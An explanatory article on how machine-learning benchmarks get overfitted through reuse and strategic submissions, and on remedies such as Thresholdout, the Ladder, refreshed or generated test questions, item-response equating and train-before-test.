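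The attacker doesn't need to see the questions either. Each submitted program can use an arbitrary fixed rule to turn the text of a question into a guess, and the final program takes a vote among the rules that scored well.

Developers keep the changes that raise a score and drop those that lower it. Over hundreds of such choices, the same bias can build up, even though no serious developer submits random guesses.

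### A holdout that survives reuse

The standard guarantee for a hidden test assumes that somebody fixed the models in advance. For k models and n items, the probability that any score is off by more than ε is at most

2k·exp(−2ε²n)

If a developer chooses 1,000 models before seeing any scores, then with 95% confidence, all their scores on a 10,000-item test will be within 2.3 points of their true scores. This margin no longer applies once the developer uses one model's score to design the next, a practice statisticians call adaptive data analysis.

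Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that an ordinary procedure can greatly overstate a classifier's accuracy. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen as if by coin toss. They used half the examples for training and kept the other half, the holdout, for testing. A simulated analyst selected 500 attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, combined them into a classifier, and tested it on the same holdout. The reported accuracy was over 63%, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data.

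Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout. The program compares the model's score on the open training data with its score on the holdout. If the two are within a threshold, say 4 points, the program reports the training score. Otherwise it reports the holdout score with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. (It also adds noise to the threshold.)

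If a model scores 70% in training and 68% on the holdout, the analyst receives the answer 70% and learns only that the two scores are close. If the model scores 85% in training and 68% on the holdout, the analyst receives the holdout score with noise added, which is a number near 68%. Adding noise hides the influence of any single item, and the technique comes from research on database privacy.

In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout estimated the accuracy to within its 4-point threshold. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes slightly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier, so Thresholdout didn't prevent real discoveries.

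The mathematical guarantee requires far more data than the experiment used. With the paper's constants, keeping 1,000 answers within 10 points of the truth, with a budget of ten, would require about 17 million holdout items. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend these values for direct use. A more practical problem for language models is that a developer can train on the open items until its model gets nearly all of them right. The gap between the two scores would then be large for every submission and would soon use up the budget.

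### How the Ladder decides what to publish

Blum and Hardt's own remedy needs no open data. They designed it for contests like those on Kaggle, a website where contestants see the test questions but not the answers. Kaggle uses part of the hidden answers for a public leaderboard during the contest and the rest for a final ranking. The Ladder would replace the rule for the public leaderboard:

1. The evaluator chooses a step size η and starts with no published score.
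2. It scores each new submission on the n hidden items.
3. If the new score beats the published best by more than η, the evaluator publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. If not, the evaluator withholds the new score and shows the old best again.

With a step of 2 points, six submissions from one contestant might go as follows.

| Submission | Score on the hidden items | What the contestant sees |
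|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 60% |
| 2 | 61.5% | 60% |
| 3 | 62.7% | 62% |
| 4 | 63.9% | 62% |
| 5 | 64.1% | 64% |
| 6 | 59.0% | 64% |

The contestant can't tell whether the sixth submission missed narrowly or by a wide margin. In the attack with random guesses, most submissions would produce no new information.

The Ladder aims to get only the best score right. Its error is the gap between the published best and the true score of the best model submitted so far. After k submissions,

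Pr(error > ε + η) ≤ exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2)·ln(4k/η) + 1)

The proof counts the different score histories a contestant could have seen. With 2-point steps, a score can rise only about 50 times between 0% and 100%, however many submissions the contestant makes. This limits the number of possible histories, and so the number of different models the contestant might have built in response. The bound holds for all of these models at once.

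With k submissions to a test of n items and a well-chosen step, the Ladder's error grows no faster than (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), while an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow like √(k/n). If a test has 10,000 items and the number of submissions rises from 100 to 10,000, the ordinary leaderboard's error can grow tenfold, while the Ladder's bound grows by about 10%.

The bound is too loose for ranking close competitors. For 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions, the tightest limit it gives on the error, with 95% confidence, is about 16 points. The Ladder did much better in tests. Blum and Hardt ran their attack, strengthened to exploit the Ladder's rule, against a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels. The Kaggle-style score soon drifted far from the true score, while the Ladder's stayed within the error they would expect from chance.

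One version of the method automatically sets the step, which is the minimum improvement needed to publish a new score. It compares the new model with the previous best item by item and sets the step at s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences and n is the number of items. If the two models disagree on 10% of 1,000 items, the step is about 1 point. If they disagree on 40%, it is about 2. A small change to the previous best model therefore needs a smaller improvement than a completely different model does.

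The Ladder requires identifying who makes each submission. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of hidden items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds.

Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version for contests where this is a risk, with one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team.

### Two checks on reused tests

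Researchers have checked popular benchmarks after years of reuse and found much less damage than in the theoretical worst case, where the scores would be meaningless.

Kaggle bases its final rankings on data for which contestants see no scores until the contest ends, so comparing public and final scores can reveal overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) did this for more than 100 contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt had found the same in a single contest on photo quality, with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. When they recalculated its leaderboards with the Ladder, only a few places in the top ten changed. Most of those places meant little anyway, because only two of the other nine leading submissions differed significantly from the top one after a correction for multiple comparisons.

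In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, it fell by 3 to 15 points. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one.

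If reuse had caused the drop, later models should have gained less on the new test than on the old one, because they came after the most reuse. The more likely cause is that the new images were slightly harder. When the new test used only the images that human labellers most reliably matched to their labels, the models scored slightly higher than on the original test. Nearly a decade of work against one public benchmark produced gains that carried over to new images, which is more encouraging than the stable ranking for an evaluator who wants training to build skill.

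Rankings can stay the same when scores fall, for several reasons. Harder images lower every model's score, often by similar amounts. Models also make many of the same mistakes, so a comparison between two of them is more precise than either score. If two equally good models disagree on 10% of 1,000 items, the standard error of the difference is 1 point, compared with 2.2 points for two models with unrelated errors that each score 50%. Blum and Hardt also suggest that researchers who use a test only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

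### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt co-wrote the papers on the reusable holdout, the Ladder and the Kaggle contests. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), and has studied why they drove progress despite their faults. Much of his answer is that a benchmark can rank models well even when it measures them badly. An accuracy figure depends on how somebody chose and labelled the images, which nobody can repeat exactly, but a ranking only needs those choices to affect all the models in much the same way. The ImageNot experiment supports this explanation, because the models kept their order even on a deliberately different dataset.

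Researchers choosing a method to build on may need only a ranking. The case for relying on a ranking is weaker for language models, because their developers prepare for a test to different extents. Their rankings also usually combine many tasks, so the order depends on the rule for combining them. Many readers also need to know how well the systems perform, which a ranking doesn't show. A hospital choosing an AI system, for example, has to know whether the best one is good enough to use.

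### Private variants at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, gets new questions from its users all the time, so developers can't memorise a fixed set of answers. Its scores are still estimates from a limited number of votes. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which each model j has a quality Rⱼ and beats model i with probability

exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rⱼ) + exp(Rᵢ))

Arena reports these qualities on the Elo scale familiar from chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes.

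*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies had tested many variants privately and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to Llama 4's release, or 43 including those on the leaderboard for image questions. Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The paper found no private tests by academic labs.

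The researchers then tried this themselves by submitting two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper discloses that many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

The private tests also gave companies data. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. To measure the effect of such data, Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with different shares of it. Raising the share from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefits on other tasks.

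Arena disputed much of this. It said that any provider could test variants under a policy public since March 2024, and that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It also pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and no human votes. Above all, it put the benefit of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that even this would disappear as new votes came in. Singh and colleagues had estimated a much larger gain from a simulation, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

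The two sides were partly measuring different things. If 50 variants are identical and each receives 3,000 votes, luck alone should put the best about 14 points too high, which is close to Arena's figure. But real variants differ. Suppose 27 variants have true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure). The best would then appear about 42 points above the average, but about 38 of those points would be real and new votes would remove only the other 4.

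Arena considers the real part a benefit, because its tests help companies find their best models. That is reasonable if voters favour the skill that matters. If they don't, private testing helps companies find the variant that voters like best. This risk was apparent in the Llama 4 release. Arena said in a statement that Meta had entered a customised version optimised for human preference and should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). In a later post, Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, objected that Arena's first response to the paper had ignored the problem of companies choosing their best score and hiding the rest. He added that the public could learn something useful from the hidden scores about how well those companies were doing.

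Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it starts, and retired models go on a public list. A company that wants a score for a model just before its release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. But companies can still test several variants, withdraw them and keep the results private. Arena did not adopt the ban on withdrawing scores or the limit on simultaneous variants (for example, three) that Singh and colleagues had asked for.

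### Copies as lottery tickets

Even if secret tests were banned, developers would still have an incentive to enter many variants. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies developers that openly enter several copies of the same model. Each copy gets its own votes, so it has its own chance of a lucky score. If ten developers with equally good models enter one each, each developer has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5/14, or 36%.

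A copy also changes the competition for the other models, which can help or hurt its developer. Hays and colleagues prove that this effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes. An extra copy then helps the developer whenever the model has a real chance, but no certainty, of winning a ranking the developer cares about.

To estimate the benefit, a simulation generated new votes as if Arena's published scores from January 2026 were correct. Some models rose seven or more places with a single copy. The gains were largest on specialised leaderboards such as coding, which had fewer than 30 votes for each pair of models, and among models with many close rivals. The very best and worst models gained little.

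The proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models. No model can score higher than one its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks A above B. If A scores 1,210 and B scores 1,230, B's score is lowered to 1,210. If A scores 1,230 and B scores 1,210, both keep their scores. The developer's best result is always A's score, so the second copy adds nothing, and the evaluator doesn't have to detect which models are copies. In the simulations, this rule nearly eliminated the gains from entering copies, and it made the overall ranking more accurate unless developers were very bad at ranking their own models.

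The scheme can still hurt an honest developer. Suppose it has a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight one that could win the ranking of open models. If the developer ranks them truthfully and the closed model scores low by chance, the open one loses points too. Separate corrections for each leaderboard solve this problem. A harder problem is that models arrive over time. A developer could enter one copy after another, look at each score, and rank every new copy above the earlier ones until one scored high by chance.

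### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | What it does about inflated scores | What it costs an honest developer |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on submissions | Leaves fewer chances for a lucky score | Fewer measurements, and a faulty run may waste one |
| Coarser or withheld scores | Reveals less about the hidden answers | No feedback on small improvements |
| Mandatory publication of all scores | Shows readers how many attempts there were | Rivals see unreleased work, and weak prototypes attract bad publicity |
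| Registration and ranking of variants | Makes the developer choose before it sees the scores | A wrong guess can hold back its best model |

Limiting a developer to three variants instead of 100 would cut the expected inflation on the 1,000-item test from 4 points to 1.3. The limit has to apply to the total number of variants tested, because a developer allowed three at a time can replace them every week and test 30 in ten weeks. Limits are probably hardest on small companies, which are less likely to have good private tests.

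Blum and Hardt's attack still works in theory if the evaluator rounds scores to the nearest 1/√n, which is 1.6 points for a test of 4,000 items. The Ladder gives much stronger protection by withholding a new score unless it beats the previous best by a set step. But with a 2-point step, a developer that makes three real improvements of half a point each sees no change and can't tell whether any of them helped.

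Mandatory publication would discourage some useful testing. LMArena, as the site was then called, argued that private tests help companies experiment and learn what to release. Its *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 private tests, alongside over 400 public models. A milder rule would require publishing only the number of variants and the spread of their scores once a model is released. Readers could then estimate how much of the model's lead was luck, and no individual prototype would be exposed.

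Registration works only if the evaluator knows which accounts belong to the same company. It also removes part of the reason for testing, since developers often enter two variants to find out which is better. The evaluator can restore most of that benefit by giving detailed scores on separate practice items, as often as developers like, and scoring only the variant they choose on the hidden items.

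## Renewing and generating test questions

Limiting feedback makes developers learn about a hidden test more slowly, but each round of feedback still reveals something. Evaluators can also replace the questions before that knowledge becomes useful. They can collect new questions from recently published material, pay experts to write them, or generate them with a program. These methods differ enormously in cost, and none of them automatically changes the kind of problem that developers train for.

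### Questions from recent material

A model can't have memorised a problem that didn't exist when its developer collected the training data. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley et al., 2024) cites research on Codeforces, a programming contest site, which found that models' results fell sharply on problems published after their training data ended. On older problems, models did better the more often a problem appeared on GitHub.

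LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, keeps adding problems from recent contests. LiveBench extends the idea to six subjects and has a program check every answer. One task inserts common misspellings into the abstract of a recent research paper and asks the model to correct them without changing anything else. Another shuffles the sentences of a recent film's synopsis and asks the model to restore their order. A third removes formulas from the published solution to an olympiad problem and asks the model to put them back in the right places. In each case the original text provides the answer key, so nobody has to judge the answers.

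Each LiveBench update is meant to replace about a sixth of the questions, which would renew the whole test roughly every six months. The new questions stay private for a month. White and colleagues mainly replace the oldest tasks and those currently easiest for models. They also limit the leaderboard to 40 to 50 models, so an update requires running at most 50 models on about 200 questions. The leaderboard has since grown. *Position* (2026), a paper about the evidence behind claims of record scores, collected results for 58 models on 21 LiveBench datasets.

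White and colleagues report that the ranking of models barely changed between updates, with a rank correlation above 0.997 each time. But the ranking could hardly have changed, because most of the questions stayed the same. The first update added 90 questions to the original 910 and replaced none, and the second replaced 132 out of 1,000. A ranking on the new questions alone would have been more informative.

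### Questions written by experts

Recent contests and news articles are good sources of new questions, but research-level problems with a single checkable answer rarely appear in public. For FrontierMath, mathematicians wrote several hundred original problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical one takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short Python function that returns its answer. All but 12 of the problems are private.

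A program can easily check whether a model's answer matches the expected one, but checking whether the expected answer is right takes another expert. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June, after human experts had gone through the problems.

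| Part of FrontierMath | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

If a third of a test's answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 67%. Heiner (2026), in *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*, calls this a "defect ceiling". He describes a developer whose score stalls at around 80% because 20% of the tasks are broken. The developer may not find out which ones until its model has solved the rest, and until then the broken tasks reward wrong behaviour and punish right behaviour. If the faults lower some models' scores more than others', they also change the ranking.

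Epoch AI's review suggests that models can now help find such errors, which should make new editions cheaper to check. Models may still miss mistakes they would make themselves, so the human review is still necessary.

Writing the problems is expensive too. Heiner gives the hypothetical example of a coding benchmark with 1,000 tasks, each of which takes an engineer 60 hours at $250 an hour. It would cost $15 million to build, plus $5 million a year to replace a third of the tasks. Heiner was speaking for Surge, which sells expert-made data and so benefits if evaluators accept large budgets. But the calculation shows why evaluators use cheaper methods, even though these have faults. Public data may already be in the models' training data, AI-written tasks tend to stay within what AI can already do, small samples give noisy results, and low-paid workers may lack the expertise to write meaningfully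 challenging tasks.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that the price rises as models improve. In its model, the power of an item to distinguish between leading models is

d = φ(b − c) × (1 − z)

Here b is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the leading models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how well developers know the item. The function φ is highest when b equals c. An item stops being useful when models become too good for it or when developers learn it, and its replacement has to be harder. Few people can write items this hard, so the paper assumes that their cost rises faster and faster with difficulty.

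Its evidence comes from micro1, a platform that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation. On average, these professionals earned 15% to 25% more per hour there than in their main jobs. The premium was 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This confirms that harder work of this kind pays better, but the difference is too small to raise costs steeply. A steep rise would have to come mainly from the number of hours spent on each item, which these figures don't measure.

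The paper also argues that private producers spend too little on good test questions, because most of the benefit goes to buyers, researchers and regulators who never pay for them. Let V be a benchmark's total value, I the investment in it, and α the share of the value that the producer receives. The best investment for society maximises V(I) − I, but the producer chooses the investment that maximises αV(I) − I. In an invented example where V = 20√I, with both in millions of dollars, the best investment is $100 million, but a producer that receives a fifth of the value spends only $4 million.

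This calculation excludes recognition, which also motivates academic evaluators. AI developers sometimes pay for tests they want, but their funding can come with conditions. For example, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. *The Benchmark Ceiling* therefore recommends public or partly public funding.

### Questions generated from rules

A generator is a program that makes up questions and works out the answers. It takes some effort to write, but can then produce new questions with almost no extra work. GSM-Symbolic, for example, turns problems from GSM8K into templates with changeable names and numbers. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 generators for subjects such as algebra, logic and games, each with a program that checks the answers. The generators' settings control a question's difficulty, structure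 and wording.

Suppose a generator produces questions like "Maria buys 4 notebooks at $3 each and pays with a $100 note. How much change does she get?" With 50 names, 20 objects, quantities from 2 to 9 and prices from $1 to $9, it can produce 50 × 20 × 8 × 9 = 72,000 questions. But the names and objects don't affect the answer, so there are only 72 calculations to learn.

| What the generator varies | Example of a change | Shortcut that still earns full marks |
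|---|---|---|
| Names and objects | Omar buys lamps | Memorise the 72 answers |
| Numbers, over a wide range | 37 lamps at $14, paid for with a $1,000 note | Multiply the first two numbers and subtract the result from the third |
| Irrelevant facts | Two of the lamps are red | Use only the number after "buys" and the two dollar amounts |
| Structure | State the change and ask for the price, or add a discount and a second purchase | No single formula works |

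The evaluator can vary the structure of the questions by having the program combine several steps. Five kinds of step give 5⁶ = 15,625 possible six-step sequences, and the question can ask for any quantity in the story. A developer could try to teach its model a separate rule for each sequence, but teaching it to work out how the quantities are related would probably be easier. The test is meant to measure that skill, so the evaluator can give developers the generator and let them train on as many questions as they like.

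Training on generated questions teaches only the part of the skill that the generator covers. If every problem uses the same few dozen phrases, a model may learn those phrases and fail on a problem that a teacher wrote. If every problem contains all the necessary information, the model never learns to notice when something is missing. Training on unlimited generated questions counts as learning the skill only if the model also does well on questions from other sources.

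Harder settings can help reveal when a model is using a shallow method. When Stojanovski and colleagues switched from easy to hard settings, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini fell by 72 percentage points on code and 34 on graph problems. They suggest that models of that time may have been applying memorised solution templates. However, a model with a sound method would also do worse on longer problems. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it solves 77% of five-step problems but 36% of 20-step problems.

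Their training experiments are more useful here. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on one group of generators and tested it on something else.

| Trained on | Tested on | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | An unseen algebra task | 5.0% | 16.7% |
| Arithmetic | An unseen arithmetic task | 89.7% | 96.0% |
| Games | An unseen game | 0% | 3.3% |
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
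| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Algebra | ARC puzzles | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Algebra, arithmetic and geometry | MATH, a set of competition problems | 48.5% | 58.2% |
| Algebra, arithmetic and geometry | GSM8K | 76.2% | 76.7% |

Practice on generated questions often improved other skills too, which is some evidence that the skills support each other. The results are uneven, though. The gain on GSM8K is smaller than its standard error of about 1.2 points, and the same kind of training raised another small model's MATH score by only 1.1 points. The training also rewarded the model for formatting its answers correctly, so a jump from nearly zero in geometry may partly come from the model learning how to present an answer.

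Developers already train models on questions from generators. *RLVE* (2025) built 400 generators, and *TRON* (2026) applies the same approach to reasoning about images, producing new questions during training and making them harder as the model improves. *RLVE* includes sorting exercises to teach reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts and checking each one, and points out that anyone who only wanted a sorted list would run a sorting program. An evaluator who also wants to teach reasoning can't judge success by how well models sort lists.

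### New questions and new tasks

New questions prevent memorisation, but a developer can still train a model for the benchmark's specific tasks. For example, a developer can copy LiveBench's spelling task by inserting errors into a million old abstracts and training a model to correct them. The model will then do well on that task in every future edition, because only the abstracts change. It has learned a useful skill, but LiveBench counts the result as language comprehension.

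LiveBench averages 18 tasks in six categories, and the spelling task makes up one eighteenth of the overall score. A 30-point improvement on this task alone would raise that score by about 1.7 points. This would have moved the seventh-placed model up to fourth in the ranking that White and colleagues published.

White and colleagues make a related criticism of a project that changed the numbers in MATH problems. Some models scored lower on the new versions, but these versions still closely resembled problems the models had probably seen in training, and didn't get harder over time.

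To discourage specialisation, the evaluator has to add new kinds of task, as LiveBench did when it introduced 50 handwritten questions about shapes and space. In the evaluation game, too, users' losses stopped growing only when the evaluator kept moving its test towards neglected tasks. Adding new kinds of task is slower and more expensive than changing the numbers in a template, because somebody has to design each task and check that the grader works. An evaluator with a limited budget could have a program renew the questions every month and have its experts design a few new tasks a year.

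### Putting different editions on one scale

When a benchmark's questions change, a score of 60% may no longer mean what it did a year earlier. This is likely with LiveBench because it replaces its easiest tasks, and average scores fell by about 1.2% between its original questions and the most recent set. Exam designers adjust for such differences by equating, which puts the results of different editions on one scale.

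Many of them use item response theory, a set of statistical models that estimate the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item together. A common version gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The formula has the same shape as the one Arena uses to compare two models, with the item in place of the opponent.

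An item's information about a test-taker's ability is a² × P × (1 − P), where P is the test-taker's chance of solving the item and a is how sharply the item separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. With a = 1, this is 0.25 for an item that the model has a 50% chance of solving, but less than 0.05 at 95%. An evaluator therefore needs about five of the easier items to learn as much as from one of the harder ones. This is a good reason for LiveBench to aim for top models to solve 30% to 70% of the questions in each task.

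To equate two editions, the evaluator usually includes some items in both. Suppose a = 1 and all the items in last year's edition had a difficulty of 0. Model X scored 73% on it, which corresponds to an ability of 1. This year, model Y scores 73% on the new items and 88% on 20 items repeated from last year. Y's score on the repeated items corresponds to an ability of 2, so the new items must have a difficulty of 1. Y is therefore better than X, even though X also scored 73% on last year's edition.

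Now suppose that Y is no better than X and the new items are no harder than the old ones, but Y's developer trained it on last year's questions. Y solves 73% of the new items, which it has not seen before, and 88% of the repeated ones, partly from memory. The evaluator sees the same figures as before and again puts Y's ability at 2. If it then treats the new items as having a difficulty of 1, a model that never trained on the test questions and scores 73% on the new items will also get a rating of 2. Memorising 20 items has distorted the whole scale, and if most developers train on old questions, the entire field will seem to improve.

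Barlevy and Neal (2011), in *Pay for Percentile*, describe the same problem in schools. Suppose an hour of coaching for the test builds k times as much skill as an hour of teaching, with k below 1, and also raises the score by u without building any skill. Teachers whose pay depends on scores will coach if

k + u > 1

The more questions or formats a test repeats, the larger u becomes. With k = 0.4, teachers teach if the test makes u = 0.3 and coach if it makes u = 0.8. In two school districts, teachers dropped writing assignments and had pupils look for mistakes in prepared passages instead. Some teachers in Arizona set story problems only in the format of one test.

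The usual alternative is to give several versions of the test to randomly chosen groups of pupils, so the groups should have the same average ability. But teachers then know that next year's pupils will get one of last year's versions, so they can coach for those versions.

Evaluators can measure how hard this year's new items are by running last year's model X on them, since a model with fixed weights keeps the same ability. Schools can't do this with pupils, who learn more between tests. If X scored 73% last year and scores 73% again, the new items are as hard as the old ones. If it scores 50%, they are about 1 logit harder, meaning that the log-odds of a correct answer have fallen from 1 to 0. X can't have memorised items written after its training ended, so the evaluator can put both editions on the same scale without repeating any questions.

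Using old models to compare the difficulty of new questions with that of earlier ones requires keeping a suitable set of those models. Developers withdraw closed models, and results from a model that fails almost every new question provide little information about how hard the questions are. LiveBench reruns dozens of models but keeps only about two versions from each family, so an evaluator that wants a long-running scale would have to preserve some older ones. It would also have to check that the new questions aren't of a kind that is unusually hard for older models.

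### Paying by rank

Barlevy and Neal propose to do without a common scale when paying teachers. Their scheme works as follows:

1. The school authority groups each pupil with pupils elsewhere who have the same earlier results and are in similar classes.
2. At the end of the year, all of them take a test, which can be completely new.
3. The authority ranks each pupil within the group. A pupil in the 70th percentile did as well as or better than 70% of comparable pupils.
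4. It adds up the percentiles of all the pupils in a class and pays the teacher a bonus in proportion to the total.

Ranks stay the same if the test is harder for everyone, or if the testing agency compresses the scale. The agency therefore doesn't need to repeat questions or formats, and teachers gain nothing by lobbying for a more generous scale.

For AI, each skill would take the place of a pupil. An evaluator would rank comparable developers on each skill and pay each developer according to the sum of its percentiles. This is nearly the same as calculating mean win rate separately for each group of comparable developers.

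The size of the prize matters. Take one skill and two equally able developers, with efforts e₁ and e₂. Each unit of effort adds one point to the model's result, and luck adds or subtracts some more. Let H(e₁ − e₂) be the first developer's chance of winning and h the rate at which this chance rises with effort. The developer maximises

prize × H(e₁ − e₂) − C(e₁)

where C is the cost of effort. When both make the same effort e, an extra unit brings in prize × h(0) and costs C′(e). If each extra point is worth R to society, the best effort is the one at which C′(e) = R. The right prize is therefore

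prize = R / h(0)

Let R be 1 and C(e) be e²/20, so that the best effort is 10 and costs 5. If the difference in luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, h(0) is about 0.04 and the prize should be 25. A developer that makes this effort wins half the time and gains 12.5 − 5 = 7.5 on average. If it makes no effort, it still wins 16% of the time but gains only 4 on average.

If the standard deviation is only 2 points, the formula gives a prize of 5. The right effort then brings in 2.5 on average but costs 5, so the developer would do better to make no effort. Barlevy and Neal's proof therefore requires chance to have a large enough effect on the result.

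*Pay by Design* reports a randomised trial of the scheme in 216 schools in western China, comparing it with bonuses based on a class's average score or average gain. Teachers in the percentile scheme did best, and pupils across the class benefited. The working-paper version describes all three schemes as rank-order tournaments, so the trial doesn't show that competition works better than other kinds of pay, though it does support ranking pupils against comparable pupils.

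AI developers meet the conditions much less well than teachers do. Barlevy and Neal expect the scheme to work best in large systems, such as all the schools in a state, where there are many comparable pupils and teachers. There are few leading AI developers, and they start with different models and different amounts of computing power. A league limited to similar developers might have two or three members, who could more easily agree to make less effort. Small teams that all adapt the same open-weight model would suit the scheme better.

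The scheme also assumes that competitors who differ in ability don't know who is stronger. But AI developers run private tests and often know roughly how they rank. Barlevy and Neal show that when competitors privately know their own ability, all of them put in less than the ideal effort. A larger prize can partly make up for this.

The biggest obstacle is probably the prize. The scheme pays the same amount for every contest won, so moving from 12th place to 11th is worth as much as moving from second to first. Customers and investors reward first place far more, so the scheme would need a government or a large buyer to fund the prize.

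Ranks also don't show whether models are improving. Barlevy and Neal suggest measuring progress with a separate test that repeats its questions, has no consequences for teachers and covers only a random sample of schools. In AI, such a test would be hard to keep free of consequences, because developers would advertise their own good scores. The evaluator could publish only the average across all models, or use old models' scores to link each wholly new test to earlier ones.

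## Giving every model the same preparation before scoring

Even when every question is new, one model may have practised the task far more than another, and the evaluator usually can't find out how much. Tune-before-test deals with this by giving every model the same extra practice before scoring. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who argue for this method, compare the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

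### How much of the newer models' lead was practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which have been through pretraining but no declared fine-tuning. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The researchers divided them at November 2023, because developers' reports from about then begin to mention practices such as mixing questions and answers into the pretraining data. To compare models of different sizes, they related accuracy A to C, the amount of computing spent on pretraining:

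A = k·max(0, log C − c₀) + δN + r

Here r is the score from guessing, c₀ is the point where models start to beat guessing, and k is how fast accuracy rises after that. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so δ is the average lead of newer models over older ones that used the same amount of computing.

The researchers then trained all the models on the same practice data for each benchmark. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks to prepare the models for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems from two open collections to prepare them for GSM8K.

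| Test | Gap between newer and older models as released | Gap after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC-Challenge, rewritten as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, rewritten as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

None of the gaps in the last column is statistically significant. The researchers also created such a gap on purpose by training one of two identical copies of each older model on the practice data. The trained copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. When both copies then received the full preparation, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each test.

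The rows for ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag help rule out leaked answers as the main explanation. Evaluators usually score these two tests without listing the options, by checking which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. The newer models had no significant lead in that format. They led only when the researchers listed the four options and asked the model to pick one, although the questions were the same. On MMLU, the lead disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the options. The newer models had apparently become better at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing much more.

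The GSM8K result is harder to call inflation. GSM8K is meant to measure skill at solving word problems, and the newer models were better at this when they were released. Equal training shows that the older models could have caught up after training on 600,000 practice problems, but that doesn't help somebody who wants to use an older model as it is. Measuring progress per unit of computing also leaves out some real gains. Llama 3 8B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of computing to train, but the smaller model costs much less to run.

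### Rankings that agree across benchmarks

If unequal practice distorts rankings, removing it should make different benchmarks agree more. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* ("train-before-test" is another name for tune-before-test). They trained each model separately for each benchmark, tried three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions.

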